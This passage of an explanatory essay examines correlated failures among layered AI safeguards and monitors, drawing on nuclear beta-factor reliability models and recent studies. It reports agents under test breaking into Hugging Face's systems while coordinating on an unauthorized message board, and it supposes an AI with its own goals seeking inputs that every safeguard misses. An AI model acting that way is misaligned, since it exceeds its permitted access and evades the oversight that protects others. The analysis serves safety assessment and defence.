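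Kohli's counts support that caution. Fitting the beta-factor model to the average pair of judges gives a β of about 0.49, and the model then predicts that all nine judges will be wrong on about 160 items. The actual number was 51. As with the four pumps earlier, the model overstates the chance that the whole group fails.

Measured correlations between models also vary widely across tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, while *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini on 62 questions. A developer therefore needs figures for the specific models and task involved.

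*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier test of seven safeguards around one model. In every pair that could be measured, the two safeguards failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, largely because some inputs were hard for several safeguards at once.

### Can copies of one model count as separate?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents worked in separate closed environments but shared an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

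Although these agents ran in separate environments, they used a small number of models, so they shared training and probably many of the same tendencies. Besides this shared cause of failure, they could influence each other through the message board, so a failure in one agent could cascade to others. Counting them as 1,200 separate chances for the attack to meet resistance would therefore be a mistake.

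But roughly 500 agents did not join. Unlike Ariane's two computers, copies of a model can act differently from one another, because they receive different inputs and their outputs are partly random. The incident also cannot be used to estimate β for safeguards, because the agents were taking a test rather than guarding anything, and more than one model was involved.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) offers a more direct measurement, a correlation of 0.92 between the failures of two agents that shared a model. If each fails in 1 case out of 10, the formula from the first section gives the chance that the second fails when the first has:

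0.1 + 0.92 × 0.9 ≈ 0.93

A second copy would then catch only about 7 per cent of the first one's failures. Replacing one agent's model with a different one reduced the association in all six comparisons. Whether the different models came from the same company made no consistent difference, though the experiment used only two replacement models.

Shared information can be a coupling factor even when the models differ. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points out that agents may fail together because they all read the same faulty evidence, such as a corrupted search index.

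### How safety cases and risk assessments treat dependence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines one that includes a claim about how quickly a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline. Detection and shutdown are separate claims, but the decision to shut down depends on what the monitoring finds. The paper notes that such claims are "not fully independent" and that its method for combining probabilities, Assurance 2.0, relies on assumptions that rule out modelling this dependence. Analysts can adjust the result by hand, but the adjustments are subjective.

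*CivicShield* (2026), a proposal for protecting government chatbots with seven layers, multiplies the layers' failure probabilities and then tests how the answer changes if failures are correlated:

P(all fail) = (product of the layers)^(1 − ρ) × (worst layer)^ρ

Here ρ runs from 0 for independence to 1 for complete dependence. For identical layers and a ρ of 0.5, the formula gives the geometric mean that the Reactor Safety Study used, so the estimate keeps falling as the designer adds layers. If each of seven layers fails in 1 case out of 10, the formula gives 1 in 10,000, but a shared weakness with a β of only 0.1 would keep the true failure rate at 1 in 100. Testing for correlation is better than ignoring it, but this formula can still make a system with many layers look much safer than it is.

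*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes spreading safeguards across different mechanisms, models and organizations, because correlated failures reduce the benefit of adding layers. This resembles the aviation approach of removing shared causes, and it does not depend on knowing how correlated the failures are, which nobody has measured.

The International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes layering more generally. Its *Second Key Update* (2025) says that developers combine safeguards to limit the effect of any single failure. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, the 2026 report illustrates this with slices of Swiss cheese, in which one layer covers the holes in another. This picture shows that the holes might line up, but deciding whether a system is safe enough requires an estimate of how often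 they do.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) argues that developers can use PRA to study interactions between components as well as individual failures. It also warns that conventional PRA relies on well-understood failures and measured probabilities, which are often unavailable for advanced AI.

### Where the comparison with pumps is weak

AI developers have no counterpart to the INL database of joint failures. After the Hugging Face incident, METR called for independent investigations of root causes. The Decoder reports that investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete records of the agents' actions and interview staff. Such investigations could eventually supply counts of joint failures, but only if developers also recorded how often their safeguards worked.

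AI researchers can collect data on joint failures more easily than nuclear engineers can. They can give two models thousands of questions in a day and count how often both get the same question wrong, while a nuclear plant may run for decades before two pumps fail together. But multiple-choice questions may be a poor guide to the rare situations in which a safeguard matters most.

AI systems also change much faster than pumps. A developer may replace a model within months, and a β measured on the old model may not apply to its replacement. If errors become more alike as models improve, an upgrade could make each layer more reliable and still raise the fraction of failures the layers share. For similar reasons, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that safety cases for advanced AI should cover the whole life of a system.

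The most important difference from a cause such as bad grease in pumps is that some causes of AI failure may act deliberately. A human attacker can search for cases that every layer misses, and so might an AI system with goals of its own. When an attacker chooses the conditions, the average failure rate in ordinary use is a poor guide to the risk. The relevant measure is how well the layers work together against an attacker trying to defeat them all, and testing each layer separately cannot provide it.

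### Why dependent layers still help

Extra layers can still reduce risk when they share weaknesses. If two safeguards each miss 1 harmful act in 10 and half of their misses come from a shared weakness, both miss about 5 in 100. That is five times what the product rule predicts, but about half the risk of using one safeguard. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data resisted some attacks better when combined with a second method that disrupts harmful processing inside the model.

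How the layers combine also matters. Kohli's panel used majority votes and did no better than its best judge, because weaker judges with similar errors could outvote that judge. But in *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 judge configurations outperformed every individual judge, even though it was worth only about 2.6 independent votes.

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, had three models extract chemical hazard warnings from web pages and took a majority vote. On the harder pages, if the models had failed independently, the two weaker ones would have both failed on about 3 runs in 70, but the vote failed on only one. The runs covered only seven substances, so this is weak evidence that dependence was low. The best model did not fail at all. They also point out that the vote-counting program is a shared component, so adding models cannot reduce the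 system's failure rate below that program's own.

In a stack of safeguards, unlike in a vote, any one layer can usually block an action. Suppose someone proposes a wrong answer to each of Kohli's 1,000 items, and any judge who disagrees can block it. The best judge alone would let through at most 282 wrong answers. All nine together would let through at most 51, even though their errors are strongly correlated.

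However, it also blocks correct answers. If all the proposed answers were correct, 710 of them would be wrongly blocked by at least one of the nine judges. Tunctürk and colleagues suggest sending cases to a human reviewer when the models disagree, which would recover many of those answers. But the reviewer would be another component that can fail, and wouldn't see the cases where every model makes the same mistake.
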